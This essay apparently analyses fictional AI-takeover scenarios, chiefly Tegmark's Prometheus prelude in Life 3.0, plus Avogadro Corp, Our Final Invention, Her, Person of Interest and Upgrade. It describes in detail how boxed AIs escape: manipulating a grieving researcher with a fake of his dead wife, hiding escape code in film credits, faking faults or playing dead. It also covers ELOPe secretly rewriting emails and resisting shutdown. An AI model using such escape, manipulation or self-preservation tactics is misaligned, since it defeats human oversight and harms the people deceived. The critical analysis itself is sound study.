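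Their AI, Prometheus, is still bad at many things that humans do easily, including dealing with people. The Omegas have focused on making it good at programming AI systems because they accept Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines will soon far surpass human intelligence. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families that they are on a company retreat. By ten it has redesigned itself once. By two in the afternoon its fifth version has astonished them, and at nightfall they put the tenth to work earning money.

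Prometheus has no internet connection. It learns from a stored copy of much of the web and can send messages and documents only to a computer the Omegas control. The Omegas first earn money on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online chores such as transcribing recordings and describing web pages. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of chore on offer and writes a simple program for each. The Omegas run these programs on computers they rent from Amazon, posing as thousands of invented workers. Every dollar they pay for computing earns them more than two dollars from chores. They keep reinvesting until they earn about $1 million a day, the most they think they can take without attracting attention.

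A security specialist on the team talks the Omegas out of making computer games, which look like the obvious next step. They estimate that Prometheus could make a game in a day, using $1 million worth of computing, and that they could sell $250 million worth of copies in a week. But a game needs full use of a customer's computer, and nobody on the team would understand Prometheus's code well enough to know what it might do there. The Omegas can run a piecework program in a sealed environment, where it turns one recording into one transcript, and wipe the memory after each job. They therefore give up games and most other software, forgoing hundreds of billions of dollars.

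The Omegas, who have to keep Prometheus contained, settle on films because a film seems too simple to help an AI escape. Prometheus watches a two-hour film in about a minute, and after a few hundred it can predict fairly well what critics and different audiences will think. On Sunday night the Omegas make popcorn and watch its first film, an animated comedy in the style of *Frozen*. At first they find it frightening and fascinating that a machine made this without human guidance. Soon the film has them laughing at its jokes and forgetting that Prometheus made it, and some of them cry at the ending.

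The company's website opens the following Friday with three animated series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. The Omegas stick to animation even when Prometheus can simulate realistic actors, because viewers might ask who the actors were. The site takes in $10 million a day after one month, has passed Netflix after two, and takes in over $100 million a day after three. According to the cover story, the series come from independent producers in places too remote for most journalists to visit. When people speculate about a powerful AI, the Omegas pay for a disinformation campaign and hire real screenwriters as decoys.

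### The arithmetic

Tegmark's growth rates are correct. Money that doubles every eight hours grows each hour by a factor of 2^(1/8), about 1.09, which matches his 9% an hour. It doubles three times a day, so it grows eightfold daily. The games plan would turn $1 million into $250 million in eight days, one to make the game and seven to sell it. That is almost exactly one doubling a day, since eight doublings would make $256 million. The hourly factor is 2^(1/24), about 1.03, which matches his 3%.

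But these rates apply to only a small part of the story. Six eight-hour doublings fit between Friday evening and Sunday evening, enough to multiply money by 64 and turn about $16,000 into about $1 million. Tegmark doesn't give the starting sum, but researchers at a rich company could surely find that much. After the weekend the piecework income stops growing, and since the Omegas never make the games, they never earn the 3% an hour expected from them. The media company's income grows tenfold between the first month and the third, so it doubles about every 18 days, a growth rate of less than 0.2% an hour.

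The sums are unlikely but not impossible. Earning $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode means selling just over 200 million episodes a day, or one for every 37 people alive in 2017, and discounts would raise that number. The first film used up most of a day's $1 million. The nine 45-minute episodes at launch run as long as three or four films, so the piecework profits from the days in between would roughly cover them.

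The piecework is harder to believe. Tegmark describes tens of thousands of people competing for it. If there were 50,000 of them, $1 million a day would come to $20 each, and someone at Amazon would probably notice newcomers taking that much of the work.

### From news to government

Over the following months the Omegas move into technology. They hire scientists and engineers in several places and send them research reports by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. Companies with no visible connection to each other start selling remarkable batteries, solar panels, medicines and robots. The robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and other industries. The companies spend much of their profit hiring people, often those who lost their jobs, for community projects, and they give generously to local politicians.

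Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add free news channels that carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. The channels pay journalists well and expose real scandals. Where a country is politically divided, each faction gets its own channel, which appears to have a different owner. Sometimes the Omegas buy the channel that a faction already trusts and improve it. Where news is censored, they do what the government requires and privately follow a motto of telling nothing but the truth, "but maybe not the whole truth". Prometheus advises them on whom to bribe and how. Other news companies can't compete with better, free channels, and more and more of them sell their businesses.

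About two years after the launch, the Omegas begin to use the trust they have built. Coverage on their channels becomes gentler toward old enemies and focuses more on the danger of nuclear war. Feature films show a war starting by accident, and documentaries describe how a nuclear winter would affect each country. Omega companies also sell or give away online courses that Prometheus tailors to each learner's language, background and level.

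These courses lead to what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences". Each video changes the viewer's mind a little and makes them want to watch another, which is likely to convince them further. To calm a conflict between two nations, the Omegas release documentaries in both that give a fairer account of how it started. They also use news items to explain who on the viewer's own side profits from keeping it going. Likeable characters from the other nation begin to appear in popular series.

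Commentators soon notice growing support for a programme with seven slogans: democracy, lower taxes, less state spending on social services, smaller military budgets, free trade, open borders, and socially responsible companies.

The programme's hidden purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power. The five slogans from lower taxes to open borders shrink the state. Democracy gives a media empire more influence over who governs, and socially responsible companies take over services governments used to provide. Parties that adopt the programme win landslides in one country after another, with candidates Prometheus has picked. A charity called the Humanitarian Alliance, which supposedly exists to coordinate the community projects, ends up with a larger budget than all governments combined and acts as a world government. The last few dictators, who refuse bribes, fall to carefully arranged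 coups and uprisings.

### What the persuasion contributes

The Omegas use five different means, often several at once.

| Means | Where the Omegas use it |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gentler coverage of old enemies, films about nuclear war, persuasion sequences, election campaigns |
| Deception | Invented pieceworkers, fake film producers, false authors for research reports, hidden owners of news channels |
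| Purchase | Journalists' salaries, existing news channels, bribes, political donations, jobs for displaced workers |
| Technology | Prometheus's redesign of itself, animation, new products, robots, better computers |
| Force | Coups and uprisings against the last dictators |

Most of what the news channels tell people seems to be true. A nuclear winter would be terrible, and some people who stir up conflicts do profit from them. But viewers are mistaken about who is talking to them. They don't know that their side's channel and the other side's have the same owner, or that the owner plans to govern both sides.

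The persuasion sequences are harder to classify. A course that teaches people well and leaves them wanting more doesn't bypass their judgement. But Prometheus chooses each video to bring the viewer closer to a conclusion the Omegas fixed in advance, and it knows far better than the viewer what will persuade them. Even if every step is a fair argument, the viewer never sees the arguments the Omegas left out.

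If the Omegas had run the same companies and community projects but used their channels only to report the news, they would still be enormously rich, and many people would still be grateful to them. Tegmark explains their popularity by noting that the poorest half of the world had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so doubling their incomes would cost only another 4%. A party that promised to protect those gains could win many elections without any persuasion sequences.

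Without the persuasion, the Omegas would probably dominate the economy but fall short of a takeover. Governments would keep their taxes, their armies and their legal power to break up or seize a company, all of which the slogans about tax and military cuts undermine. Losing the deception would be worse for the Omegas, because governments would learn in the first few weeks that a handful of researchers had a superintelligent machine. The Omegas themselves expect kidnappers in that case.

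Tegmark also describes a faster takeover that needs no persuasion. If the chief executive hadn't cared about approval and elections, he could have had Prometheus design weapons that his opponents wouldn't even understand. In the prelude, the team instead uses persuasion, which makes its takeover popular and fairly peaceful.

### Who holds the power

Prometheus never disobeys in the prelude. It answers questions and stays in its box, while people decide what to do with the answers. Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, points out that the AI doesn't go rogue, which is easy to miss. Nautilus printed the prelude under the line "How AI might take over the world." Mind Matters' 2018 piece *How AI could run the world* criticizes Tegmark for never explaining why Prometheus would want anything. Prometheus doesn't need its own goals in the prelude, because it works toward those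 of the Omegas.

The prelude is about a few people gaining power that nobody else can check, not about a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In the fourth chapter, Tegmark asks what would happen if the chief executive had secretly shared the aims of Hitler or Stalin, or if power had corrupted him. Prometheus could read every message and listen to every call. Everyone might have to wear a bracelet that tracks them and can punish or kill them. An automated police force would carry out orders to massacre people, which human police sometimes refuse. The prelude could lead to this ending without any changes, since a tyrant who wanted people's trust would also begin with honest news and good schools.

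Wyatt, reviewing the book, finds most of it relentlessly optimistic, in the manner of the Silicon Valley elite. The prelude does read that way, with tax cuts and open borders leading to peace and better schools. But Tegmark also uses the good news to test the reader. He ends the prelude by asking what the Omegas' plan was. In the fourth chapter he asks readers whether they would like to see such a takeover or prevent it, and only afterwards admits that he doesn't know the Omegas' goal.

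The weak point is the idea that Prometheus is only a tool. The Omegas follow a growth plan that it wrote in its first week, and they bribe the people it recommends. By then its abilities far exceed theirs, so they depend on advice they can't check, which was also the problem with Good's docile machine. Prometheus's confinement seems to have loosened as well. It starts out with no internet connection, yet later it finds news stories by monitoring the internet in real time. Presumably the Omegas feed it the data, but the prelude doesn't explain how. A suspicious reader could conclude that Prometheus is already running the team, and nothing in the prelude rules that out.

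### Steve's wife

In the second telling, under the heading "Prometheus Takes Over the World", Tegmark drops the assumption that Prometheus will stay in its box. He starts with its motive for escaping, supposing that the Omegas have given it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. He asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and that a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and asked you to help humanity flourish. You want to help, but they won't let you out to show them how to plant food, and you can't leave them a list until you have taught them to read. You would probably try to escape, both for their sake and for yours.

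Prometheus is in the same position with the Omegas, so it has a reason to break out even if it feels no resentment or longing for freedom. Tegmark also thinks it would not stay loyal to the people who gave it the goal. He compares it with humans, whose genes gave them a desire for sex because sex spreads the genes. Many people still have that desire but use birth control.

Prometheus then looks for the team member who will be easiest to manipulate. It knows who the Omegas are from the stored data and can tell them apart by how they type. It chooses Steve, a junior researcher whose wife recently died in a traffic accident. One night, when Steve is working alone at the terminal, Prometheus makes his wife appear on the screen and ask whether it is him.

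She says she can't see him because the camera is off, and begs him to type "yes" if he is there. The team's rules forbid members from telling Prometheus anything about themselves, but it has never asked for forbidden information before and everyone has relaxed a little. He types "yes." Next she asks him to turn on the camera, saying she is terrified that his colleagues will delete her and wants to see him at least once more. He knows this is a more serious breach, but it feels harmless, and he does it.

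Prometheus has built her from videos, social media posts and her own books and stories. She looks and sounds right but knows almost nothing about the couple's private life, so she cries, asks how he and their friends have coped, and never gives him time to question her. Once the camera is on, Prometheus can see which of her gestures he recognises, and it improves the imitation as they talk. She explains the gaps by telling him she needs his help to recover her memories. By the time he goes home, he believes she is really his wife, in a state something like recovery from a stroke.

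They agree to tell nobody. The following night he brings in her old laptop, which holds her diaries, emails and photographs, and connects it to the terminal. The building blocks all wireless signals, so he sees little danger. She now remembers more about their marriage than he does, though she takes care not to overwhelm him. He takes the laptop home with a video message from her. She wears her wedding dress in it and says that Prometheus could give her a living body if only the Omegas allowed it to do more. While he watches, software that Prometheus has hidden on the laptop gets onto the internet, and Prometheus has escaped before the video ends.

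Like Ava with Caleb, the AI works on a lonely man's affection and gets him to keep a secret. But Caleb knows he is helping Ava escape, while Steve never decides to release anything. He breaks three rules for his wife's sake, and each time the risk looks small. This wouldn't count as a win for the AI under Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box games, which require the keeper to let the AI out deliberately.

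It is an ugly case of manipulation, and also of deception, since the woman on the screen isn't his wife. Con artists already exploit grief and ask for small favours before large ones, but no human could impersonate a dead woman on video to her own husband and adjust the performance to his facial expressions as he watches. Cruder versions have since become a common crime. A July 2026 article in Nautilus describes scammers who manipulate people with the cloned voices of their loved ones.

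The Omegas also make it very easy. They leave Steve, a bereaved junior colleague, alone with Prometheus at night, on a terminal that can show him video. Tegmark himself says that the team's security has glaring flaws. The Omegas could have required two people at the terminal, recorded every session and allowed only text. Tegmark doubts that this would be enough, because Prometheus could offer people so much of what they crave that a whole group might change sides. That may be true, but the Steve episode isn't evidence for it, because Steve is alone and would be ashamed to tell his colleagues what he is doing.

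### Other ways out

Tegmark argues that fixing the problem with Steve wouldn't keep Prometheus contained. Prometheus produces far more material than anyone can inspect, so it could hide an attack on viewers' computers inside a film. It could fake a hardware fault so that the Omegas carry part of it out of the room for testing. The Omegas might even release it on purpose, because they are confident that it shares their goals. Tegmark thinks the best escape methods would be ones that no human can imagine, and that if a superintelligence did escape, people would probably never learn how.

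One of his alternatives is another story about persuasion. Fred, who tends to see patterns everywhere, notices that the first letters of the lines in a film's closing credits spell out a message. It leads him to a puzzle with a large prize for the first person to solve it, so he has a reason not to tell anyone. He follows the instructions, plays an enjoyable game for hours and wins more than $10,000, while the program he has unknowingly put together frees Prometheus. Afterwards Prometheus keeps him busy with more games and money until it no longer matters what he says.

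Fred is a much easier target than Steve. Nobody has warned him, he doesn't know that Prometheus exists, and he does nothing that looks wrong. Prometheus doesn't need him in particular. If no one had spotted the first clue, it could have planted more obvious ones until someone did. This is the easy task on Bostrom's list, recruiting a helper, and the film company's whole audience gives the AI a chance to find one. The Omegas had chosen films because they thought films couldn't help Prometheus escape.

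After the breakout, Prometheus repeats what the Omegas had done, but faster. It earns its first million in a day, initially using hijacked computers. It then sells the games the Omegas had been afraid to make. It hires spokespeople who believe they have joined a large organisation, although almost everyone they meet by video is a simulation. It fills the internet with articles, reviews and comments until it dominates public discussion.

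A free Prometheus needs people only for a short time, until it has built robots and secret factories in mine shafts. After that, it can ignore what people think. The Omegas needed voters to the end because they were too afraid of a breakout to let Prometheus build machines of its own.

### What Tegmark wants from the story

Tegmark tells readers to take the plots of both versions "with a grain of salt" and says they mainly show how little anyone knows about what will happen. He chose such fast and dramatic scenarios because, if people can't convince themselves that a scenario is extremely unlikely, they need to understand it well enough to take precautions in time.

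He also uses the story to correct some popular ideas. Prometheus is very capable and doesn't fully share the goals of the people around it, which is enough for it to cause trouble without being evil, conscious or a robot. Tegmark calls the armed robots of the *Terminator* films silly, but he objects mainly that they distract people from realistic risks. Johnson sees the same lesson in the opening of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In both books, he writes, the AI gains power by an economic route that nobody would have expected.

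The prelude ends with questions to the reader, including whether anything like it could happen and whether they would want it to. In a 2017 interview about *Life 3.0*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark asked whose goals a powerful AI should serve, and whether they should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of ISIS. He said that this couldn't be left to "tech nerds like myself". Tegmark is president of the institute, which campaigns on these questions, so he had a cause to promote as well as a book. The story of the Omegas suits that cause well, because they decide the future of the whole species without asking anyone.

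### Rivals, secrets and obedient audiences

In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the story's opening premise that no other team on Earth comes remotely close to the Omegas. He argued that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually had only modest leads. He thought the speed of the story depended on some simple, undiscovered design that would make a computer more intelligent in general before it had learned to do anything in particular. People don't learn that way, he argued, since students mostly pick up specific skills and are famously bad at using them elsewhere. Hanson allowed that a team that found such a design might well stay ahead of everyone, but he didn't think this was a reason to expect anyone to find one.

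Hanson got one detail wrong when he wrote that Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware. In the prelude, its computers fill long rows of racks. Tegmark explains in the fourth chapter that this hardware made up for poor software at the start, which left room for rapid gains once the software improved.

Tegmark concedes in the book that the Omegas made money so quickly only because they had a monopoly. If other companies had owned similar software, the price of piecework would have dropped to almost nothing. If AI improved slowly, over decades, competitors would have time to catch up, and he says that respected researchers disagree about whether progress will be slow or fast. Hanson thought a 350-page book should have argued the point in detail. His complaint is fair, since everything after the first weekend depends on that point. The AI industry that Johnson describes in 2026 also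 looks more like Hanson's picture, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity trying to outdo each other and Chinese companies threatening to overtake them.

In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett questioned how Prometheus could know so much, saying that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models have since weakened this objection by learning a great deal about the world from text, including how to talk to people.

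The secrecy is much harder to accept. The lawyers who hide the Omegas' ownership of all those companies must have some idea who the owners are. Even in the prelude, observers suspect a political agenda before the persuasion phase has begun, and it later comes out that the Omegas controlled the groups that bought up other people's news channels. Nothing happens as a result. Tegmark admits in the fourth chapter that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would be difficult even today. He offers another version, in which armed federal agents end the takeover by persuasion when they raid the headquarters, seize Prometheus and put it to work for the government. The agents might also be impostors working for a foreign state or a competitor.

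The prelude tries to explain why governments react so weakly. Change comes too fast for opponents to agree on a response, and failing industries compete for bailouts. The Omegas have taken the right's slogans, while the left dislikes the cuts to services but welcomes smaller armies and less poverty. This is a reasonable account of elected politicians. It is less convincing for tax inspectors, intelligence agencies and generals, who have less need to be popular and whose budgets the Omegas are cutting.

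Mind Matters mocks the prelude as a world of "dogma-tainment" whose viewers blindly follow what they see. That is unfair to the plot, because the Omegas spend two years earning trust with good journalism and make most people's lives better. But the complaint has some basis, since none of their series flops and no message backfires. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a Guardian review that Mind Matters quotes, had almost the opposite worry. He thought crude AI would be able to manipulate people's desires long before a superintelligence arrived.

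In his fourth chapter, Tegmark points out weaknesses in the Omegas' box, secrecy and monopoly, but he never asks whether the persuasion sequences would work. The prelude offers one real precedent, the sympathetic minority television characters who, in his view, helped the civil rights and gay rights movements. Those movements took decades and also had marches, court cases and millions of committed people, so it is hard to tell how much the characters contributed. The Omegas get their results within a few years, in nearly every country, from viewers who don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them.

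## Manipulative machines in other films, series and books of the decade

Prometheus in *Life 3.0* can use a film studio, a chain of news channels and the face of a dead woman. Other writers of the decade gave their machines much less. In one novel, the AI starts with only other people's email. In Spike Jonze's *Her*, the machine wins a man's complete devotion but doesn't use it for anything resembling a takeover.

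### The email program that saved its own budget

William Hertling was a working programmer when he wrote *Avogadro Corp* (2011). In *the lost kickstarter campaign*, Hertling (2014) recalls that a friend challenged him to describe how an artificial intelligence could be born, and that he answered by extrapolating from known programming techniques. The company in the novel sells advertising around a search engine and runs a popular email service, and is plainly modelled on Google.

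Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014) describes the plot in detail. David Ryan leads the Email Language Optimization Project, or ELOPe, which goes beyond a grammar checker by suggesting wording that makes an email more likely to get the sender what he wants. The email service carries everyone's messages, so ELOPe can study how the recipient has responded to other people and tailor its advice to that person. In the pilot test it works uncannily well, even on members of Ryan's team who know ELOPe has improved the text they are reading.

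ELOPe also uses so much computing power that the head of the email division threatens to throw it off the servers. Ryan can't make the program faster in time, but he built it to persuade people, so he uses it to try to persuade his bosses to give him more servers. In a single night he gives ELOPe access to all the company's internal email and lets it silently alter messages, with the goal of defending and advancing the project.

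The project soon has 5,000 servers that used to belong to other divisions. Employees who look into it too closely lose access to their accounts or follow false leads. ELOPe also reads private chats and listens to phone calls, according to Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*. It talks developers into connecting it to more systems, and it uses fake press releases to manipulate other companies and even whole countries. Wayland (2012) adds that it requests remote-controlled weapons for an offshore data centre, and that Ryan can't remove his code when he tries. Gene Keyes, an employee who distrusts computers, pieces the evidence together using paper records, which ELOPe can't edit.

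ELOPe's original purpose is ordinary persuasion, since the sender sees the suggested wording and decides whether to use it. Ryan's change turns this into deception, because a manager who approves a request for servers thinks he is answering a colleague, who doesn't know what was sent under her name. Ryan set up this deception before the program had done anything he didn't intend.

ELOPe doesn't obviously need superhuman persuasion. Howitt says that most security professionals have already seen all its techniques, which are standard ways of tricking people into giving access. A human forger who could secretly rewrite every email in a large company would probably get his servers too. ELOPe's main advantages are that it can intercept everyone's conversations and handle all of them at once.

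The plot also needs no malice. Ryan supplied the goal, and extra servers, friendly managers and baffled critics all help to achieve it. Reviewers disagree about whether ELOPe has a mind. Howitt calls it sentient, and Portland Book Review's *Entertaining and Thrilling* describes software that is "thinking on its own". Fourmilab leaves the question open and compares ELOPe with Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!* and that almost nobody considers conscious. Howitt also liked that the novel spends little time on self-awareness and more on how easily a machine could fool people into working for it. ELOPe could get the servers without being aware of anything.

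Portland Book Review includes murder among the steps ELOPe takes to avoid a shutdown. Wayland finds ELOPe "fairly benign" but apparently willing to kill in what it takes to be self-defence. He also reports that the world seems to grow more peaceful once ELOPe has spread beyond the company, which makes it less clear that anyone should fight it. In the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), set ten years later, ELOPe's existence is still a secret and the company's chief executive has become president of the United States, "doubtless with the help of ELOPe", according to Fourmilab. This comes close to a takeover, since voters can hardly contest a power they have never heard of. The sequel is about rival programs that challenge ELOPe.

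### What the Busy Child might offer

The AI at the start of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) has no email to rewrite. A Science News review of the book describes Barrat as a documentary filmmaker who chronicles his discussions with the scientists and engineers developing AI.

In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat imagines a program that its makers call the Busy Child. It rewrites itself every few minutes, becoming 3% more intelligent each time, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic works, since a thousandfold increase takes about 234 improvements of 3%, or one every 12 minutes. It is much less clear what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean. The makers let the program absorb a huge store of human knowledge from the internet before disconnecting it, so it knows a great deal about people in general, but Barrat doesn't say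 what it knows about its keepers in particular.

Barrat never shows the Busy Child speaking to its makers. After setting the scene, he discusses what it might do and asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by talking mice. To get out, you might offer them a recipe for a wonderful cheese torte and plans for a machine that turns garbage into more of it. You might promise them money, cleverer brains or immortality. You could also warn them that mice are too error-prone to handle dangerous technologies such as genetic engineering without your help, which would worry the cleverest mice most.

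Barrat thinks a promise of protection might work better than any of these gifts. The AI could tell the mice that the cats are presumably building a superintelligence too, and that whichever side releases one first will win. For humans, the mice and cats become nation X and nation Y. This is the most plausible of the offers because it appeals to a fear the keepers already have, and the AI needn't invent anything. Even if the AI is right about nation Y, it could still be the greater danger.

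The Busy Child could also use less friendly methods, such as making threats, or run copies of itself against each other to find the best approach. It could play dead for a year or pretend to have lost its intelligence, in the hope that someone would plug in a laptop to find out what had gone wrong. Tegmark's Prometheus could try a similar trick by faking a hardware fault. Barrat expects the AI to rank all its strategies and use them as quickly as it can without frightening its keepers into switching it off.

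Barrat leaves open whether the machine would lie. He first assumes it bargains honestly, then asks what would happen if it never told the truth, and concludes that its keepers couldn't tell the difference. Because they have never bargained with anything like it, they treat it as a person. Barrat warns that this is a serious mistake, but he has just asked his readers to imagine what they would do in the machine's position, and most of his examples of bargaining come from that exercise.

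Barrat is sure that the AI would win. He compares the keepers to the chess grandmasters who felt that playing IBM's Deep Blue was "like a wall coming at you". But a keeper can stop listening, unlike a chess player, who has to answer every move. Barrat gives his keepers one unbreakable rule, never to connect the machine to a network, and then says that the machine would beat them anyway. He doesn't write the conversation in which they break the rule. Readers of Yudkowsky's AI-box games also know who won but not what anyone said.

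Persuasion matters only at the start of Barrat's scenario. Once the guards have given in and the AI has escaped, it might seize control of electricity and water supplies, blackmail people into building what it needs, and finally take the planet apart with microscopic machines. It does this without hatred, and Barrat calls it a fallacy to assume that a superintelligence would be homicidal like HAL or Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. He says it is just as irrational to assume that it would love us.

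### Samantha, who wants nothing from the door

Theodore Twombly, the human hero of *Her* (2013), does work something like ELOPe's, writing intimate letters for strangers to send as their own. He has written one couple's letters to each other for eight years, and he once mentioned the woman's crooked little tooth in one of them because he had noticed it in a photograph. He is good at expressing other people's feelings, but he is putting off his divorce and spends his evenings playing video games.

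In Jonze's screenplay for *Her* (2011), Theodore buys an operating system after seeing an advertisement for "an intuitive entity that listens to you, understands you, and knows you." The set-up program asks whether he is social, remarks that he sounds hesitant, and asks whether he would like a male or female voice. It then asks about his relationship with his mother and cuts him off mid-answer. The system names itself Samantha. She asks whether he minds if she looks through his hard drive, and he says, "Um... okay." She goes through several thousand old work emails and finds 86 funny enough to keep. Within a few scenes, she has also learned about his break-up from his messages and asks when he will be ready to date.

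In its review of the film, *Sight & Sound* (2014) found it striking how irresistible such a system would be, and thought the film was perceptive about how lonely many people are.

Samantha's early conversations with Theodore are much like Ava's with Caleb. Both men are lonely. Each machine reads the man's moods, encourages him to talk about his losses and confides a longing of its own. Ava wants to stand at a busy crossing, and Samantha imagines walking beside Theodore in a body and having him scratch an itch on her back. She then tells him she is afraid that her feelings may be "just programming". That confession would also work well for a con artist talking to a man who has just admitted that he is lonely, and a reader who had only these pages couldn't rule out that Samantha was manipulating him.

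But Samantha does not behave like a con artist. When friends try to set Theodore up with a woman, Samantha praises the woman, whispers "Do it... Do it... Do it!" and books the restaurant. A machine trying to make him dependent on it would have little reason to do that. She pressures him, but openly and playfully. The date goes badly, he comes home drunk and unhappy, and he is the first to say he wishes he could touch Samantha. She never asks him to keep a secret or to give her access to something that isn't his.

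The rest of the film makes it harder to clear her completely of manipulation. She sends a collection of his letters to a publisher without asking him. She brings in a woman to act as her body, despite his reluctance, and the evening is a disaster. Late in the film he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she says there are 8,316 others and she is in love with 641 of them. He had assumed she was his alone, and she had let him, which is a serious omission. But she answers truthfully as soon as he asks, and nothing in the film suggests that she kept quiet to hold on to him.

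In *Her*, Elements Software, the company that sells Samantha, is a better suspect than Samantha herself. It designed the questions about Theodore's mother and built a product to fit his answers. If it had used Samantha to sell him things, the film would be a story about manipulation, but Jonze more or less forgets the company after showing its advertisement.

At the end, all the operating systems leave together for some kind of existence that humans can't share. Wright and Nelson, in *You're dating your computer?*, describe a loss in which the thing you love both leaves and outgrows you. Theodore writes his former wife an apology and goes up to the roof with his friend Amy. Samantha has changed his life as much as Ava changes Caleb's, though probably for the better.

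The operating systems in *Her* are far better placed for a takeover than Ava is. They can read their owners' correspondence, many people trust them, and some are in love with them. They give this up because they don't want power, so *Her* belongs among these stories only as a comparison. It shows that people can become very strongly attached to a machine, but a takeover also requires the machine, or somebody behind it, to use that attachment to gain control.

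### Working for Samaritan without knowing it

*Person of Interest*, which Jonathan Nolan created for the American network CBS, has two powerful AIs. Harold Finch built the first, the Machine, for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It searches the country's calls, emails and camera feeds for signs of planned violence. Finch feared what others might do with it, so he made it give out only a person's social security number, and people have to work out whether that person is a future victim or a killer.

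The second AI, Samaritan, has no such restraint. It comes online at the end of the third season, in 2014, after a private company, Decima Technologies, gets the government to open its surveillance feeds. To prepare for this, the company's head, John Greer, has secretly created Vigilance, a violent group whose members believe they are fighting government surveillance. A bombing blamed on Vigilance gives officials a reason to accept Samaritan, so the activists help to install the kind of system they oppose. Humans alone carry out this manipulation, probably the most elaborate in the series, before Samaritan is running.

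Once it is running, Samaritan influences people who differ in how much they know about it. Greer serves it knowingly and enthusiastically. Government officials think they are its customers because it identifies terrorists for them to catch, and they don't see what else it is doing. Other people don't know it exists. In the episode "Nautilus" (2014), a gifted student named Claire Mahoney follows a trail of puzzles marked with a shell. Finch tries to talk her out of it, but she has lost her parents and wants to be part of something important, and Samaritan recruits her. Tegmark used a similar lure three years later for Fred, who solves a puzzle hidden in a film's credits. Fred never finds out what he has done, whereas Samaritan wants Claire as a willing agent.

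Samaritan can watch almost anyone through cameras and phones, so it knows far more about strangers than Ava could learn from Caleb's face. It offers officials security and recruits a purpose. It also has people killed, so it relies much less on persuasion than Ava or Samantha does. Its most useful deception is hiding who gives the orders, because a person who gets a plausible instruction from an apparent employer doesn't have to trust a machine.

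The series also shows a long attempt at manipulation that fails, which is rare in these stories. Samaritan's agents capture Sameen Shaw, one of Finch's allies, and put her through simulated escapes in the hope that she will lead them to the Machine. The episode "6,741" (2016) is named after the number of the simulation that viewers have been watching without knowing it. Samaritan controls everything Shaw sees and hears and has thousands of earlier attempts to learn from, yet she shoots herself in the simulation rather than betray her friends. The writers decided that she would hold out, as Garland decided that Caleb would give in.

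Samaritan has enormous power for about two seasons and comes close to a takeover. It doesn't last, because Finch and the Machine keep fighting Samaritan and destroy it in the last episode.

### The chip that made its own opportunity

Ava, Samantha and Samaritan all find people who are already lonely. The machine in Leigh Whannell's film *Upgrade* (2018) makes its victim desperate first.

Grey Trace repairs old cars by hand and dislikes computers. He and his wife Asha visit one of his customers, the reclusive inventor Eron Keen, who shows them a chip called STEM. On the way home their self-driving car goes off course and crashes. Four men kill Asha and leave Grey paralysed from the neck down. Months later, after Grey has tried to kill himself, Eron offers to implant STEM in Grey's spine so that he can move again, on condition that he tells nobody. Grey accepts, then discovers that the chip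 can talk to him.

STEM is polite and helpful. It spots a clue to one of the killers in the police footage and suggests that they investigate. When the killer attacks Grey, STEM says it can fight for him if he gives permission. Grey agrees, then watches in horror as his body kills the man. He still goes after the other killers. When Eron tries to shut the chip down, STEM directs Grey to a hacker who can prevent it. The hacker's work also lets STEM act without Grey's permission.

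Grey learns only at the end that STEM was behind the attack. It had been controlling Eron for some time and wanted a human body. Grey had agreed to the operation, the investigation and the visit to the hacker, and each choice was reasonable given the facts he had. STEM had arranged those facts, whereas Ava has to work with Caleb as he is, and even Prometheus has to wait for an Omega whose wife has died. STEM doesn't need to be especially eloquent, because a paralysed widower will accept an offer of movement and revenge from almost anyone.

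Much of this is violence, and the last step involves no persuasion. Grey fights for control of his body until his mind gives way and retreats into a dream in which Asha is alive. STEM then walks off in his body, with complete and probably permanent control over one person. That is horrifying but far short of a takeover. The method is also hard to distinguish from ordinary crime. A human gangster could cripple a man and then send a friendly stranger to offer help, although, unlike STEM, he couldn't listen from inside the man's spine.

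### How typical these stories were

The biggest AI films of the 2010s were still about machines that fight. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), in which a robot lifts a city to drop it on the Earth, earned about $1.4 billion worldwide. *Her* and *Ex Machina* each earned less than $50 million, and *Upgrade* earned even less. Two more *Terminator* films came out, in 2015 and 2019. Curtin argues in *Apocalypse Delayed* that viewers of *Terminator 2* (1991) mostly remember the apocalypse, although one of its two androids spends the film protecting a boy. Curtin quotes Yisong Yue, a computing professor at Caltech, who calls many of the ways AI kills us in such films "completely ludicrous".

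*Person of Interest* is the main exception in popularity. More than ten million Americans watched a typical episode in its early seasons, but the show was largely a crime drama then, and Samaritan arrived later.

A 2021 study by Saffari and colleagues, summarised by Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) in *Position*, examined 108 AI robots in the 134 science-fiction films rated highest on IMDb. Of these robots, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level. These figures don't measure how common manipulative machines are. The study also found a common plot, in which humans look down on self-aware machines that want to survive, and the machines, superior in mind and body, threaten humanity.

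*Ex Machina* fits parts of that plot quite well. But the sample isn't limited to the 2010s, and highly rated films aren't necessarily typical. The figures Altmeyer and colleagues report cover the robots' appearance and whether they can hold a conversation, but don't separate machines that persuade from machines that shoot. A definition based on robots also fits Ava much better than an email program. It is fair to conclude that stories of takeover by persuasion were a visible minority, at least among the expensive films, but nobody seems to have measured how large a minority.

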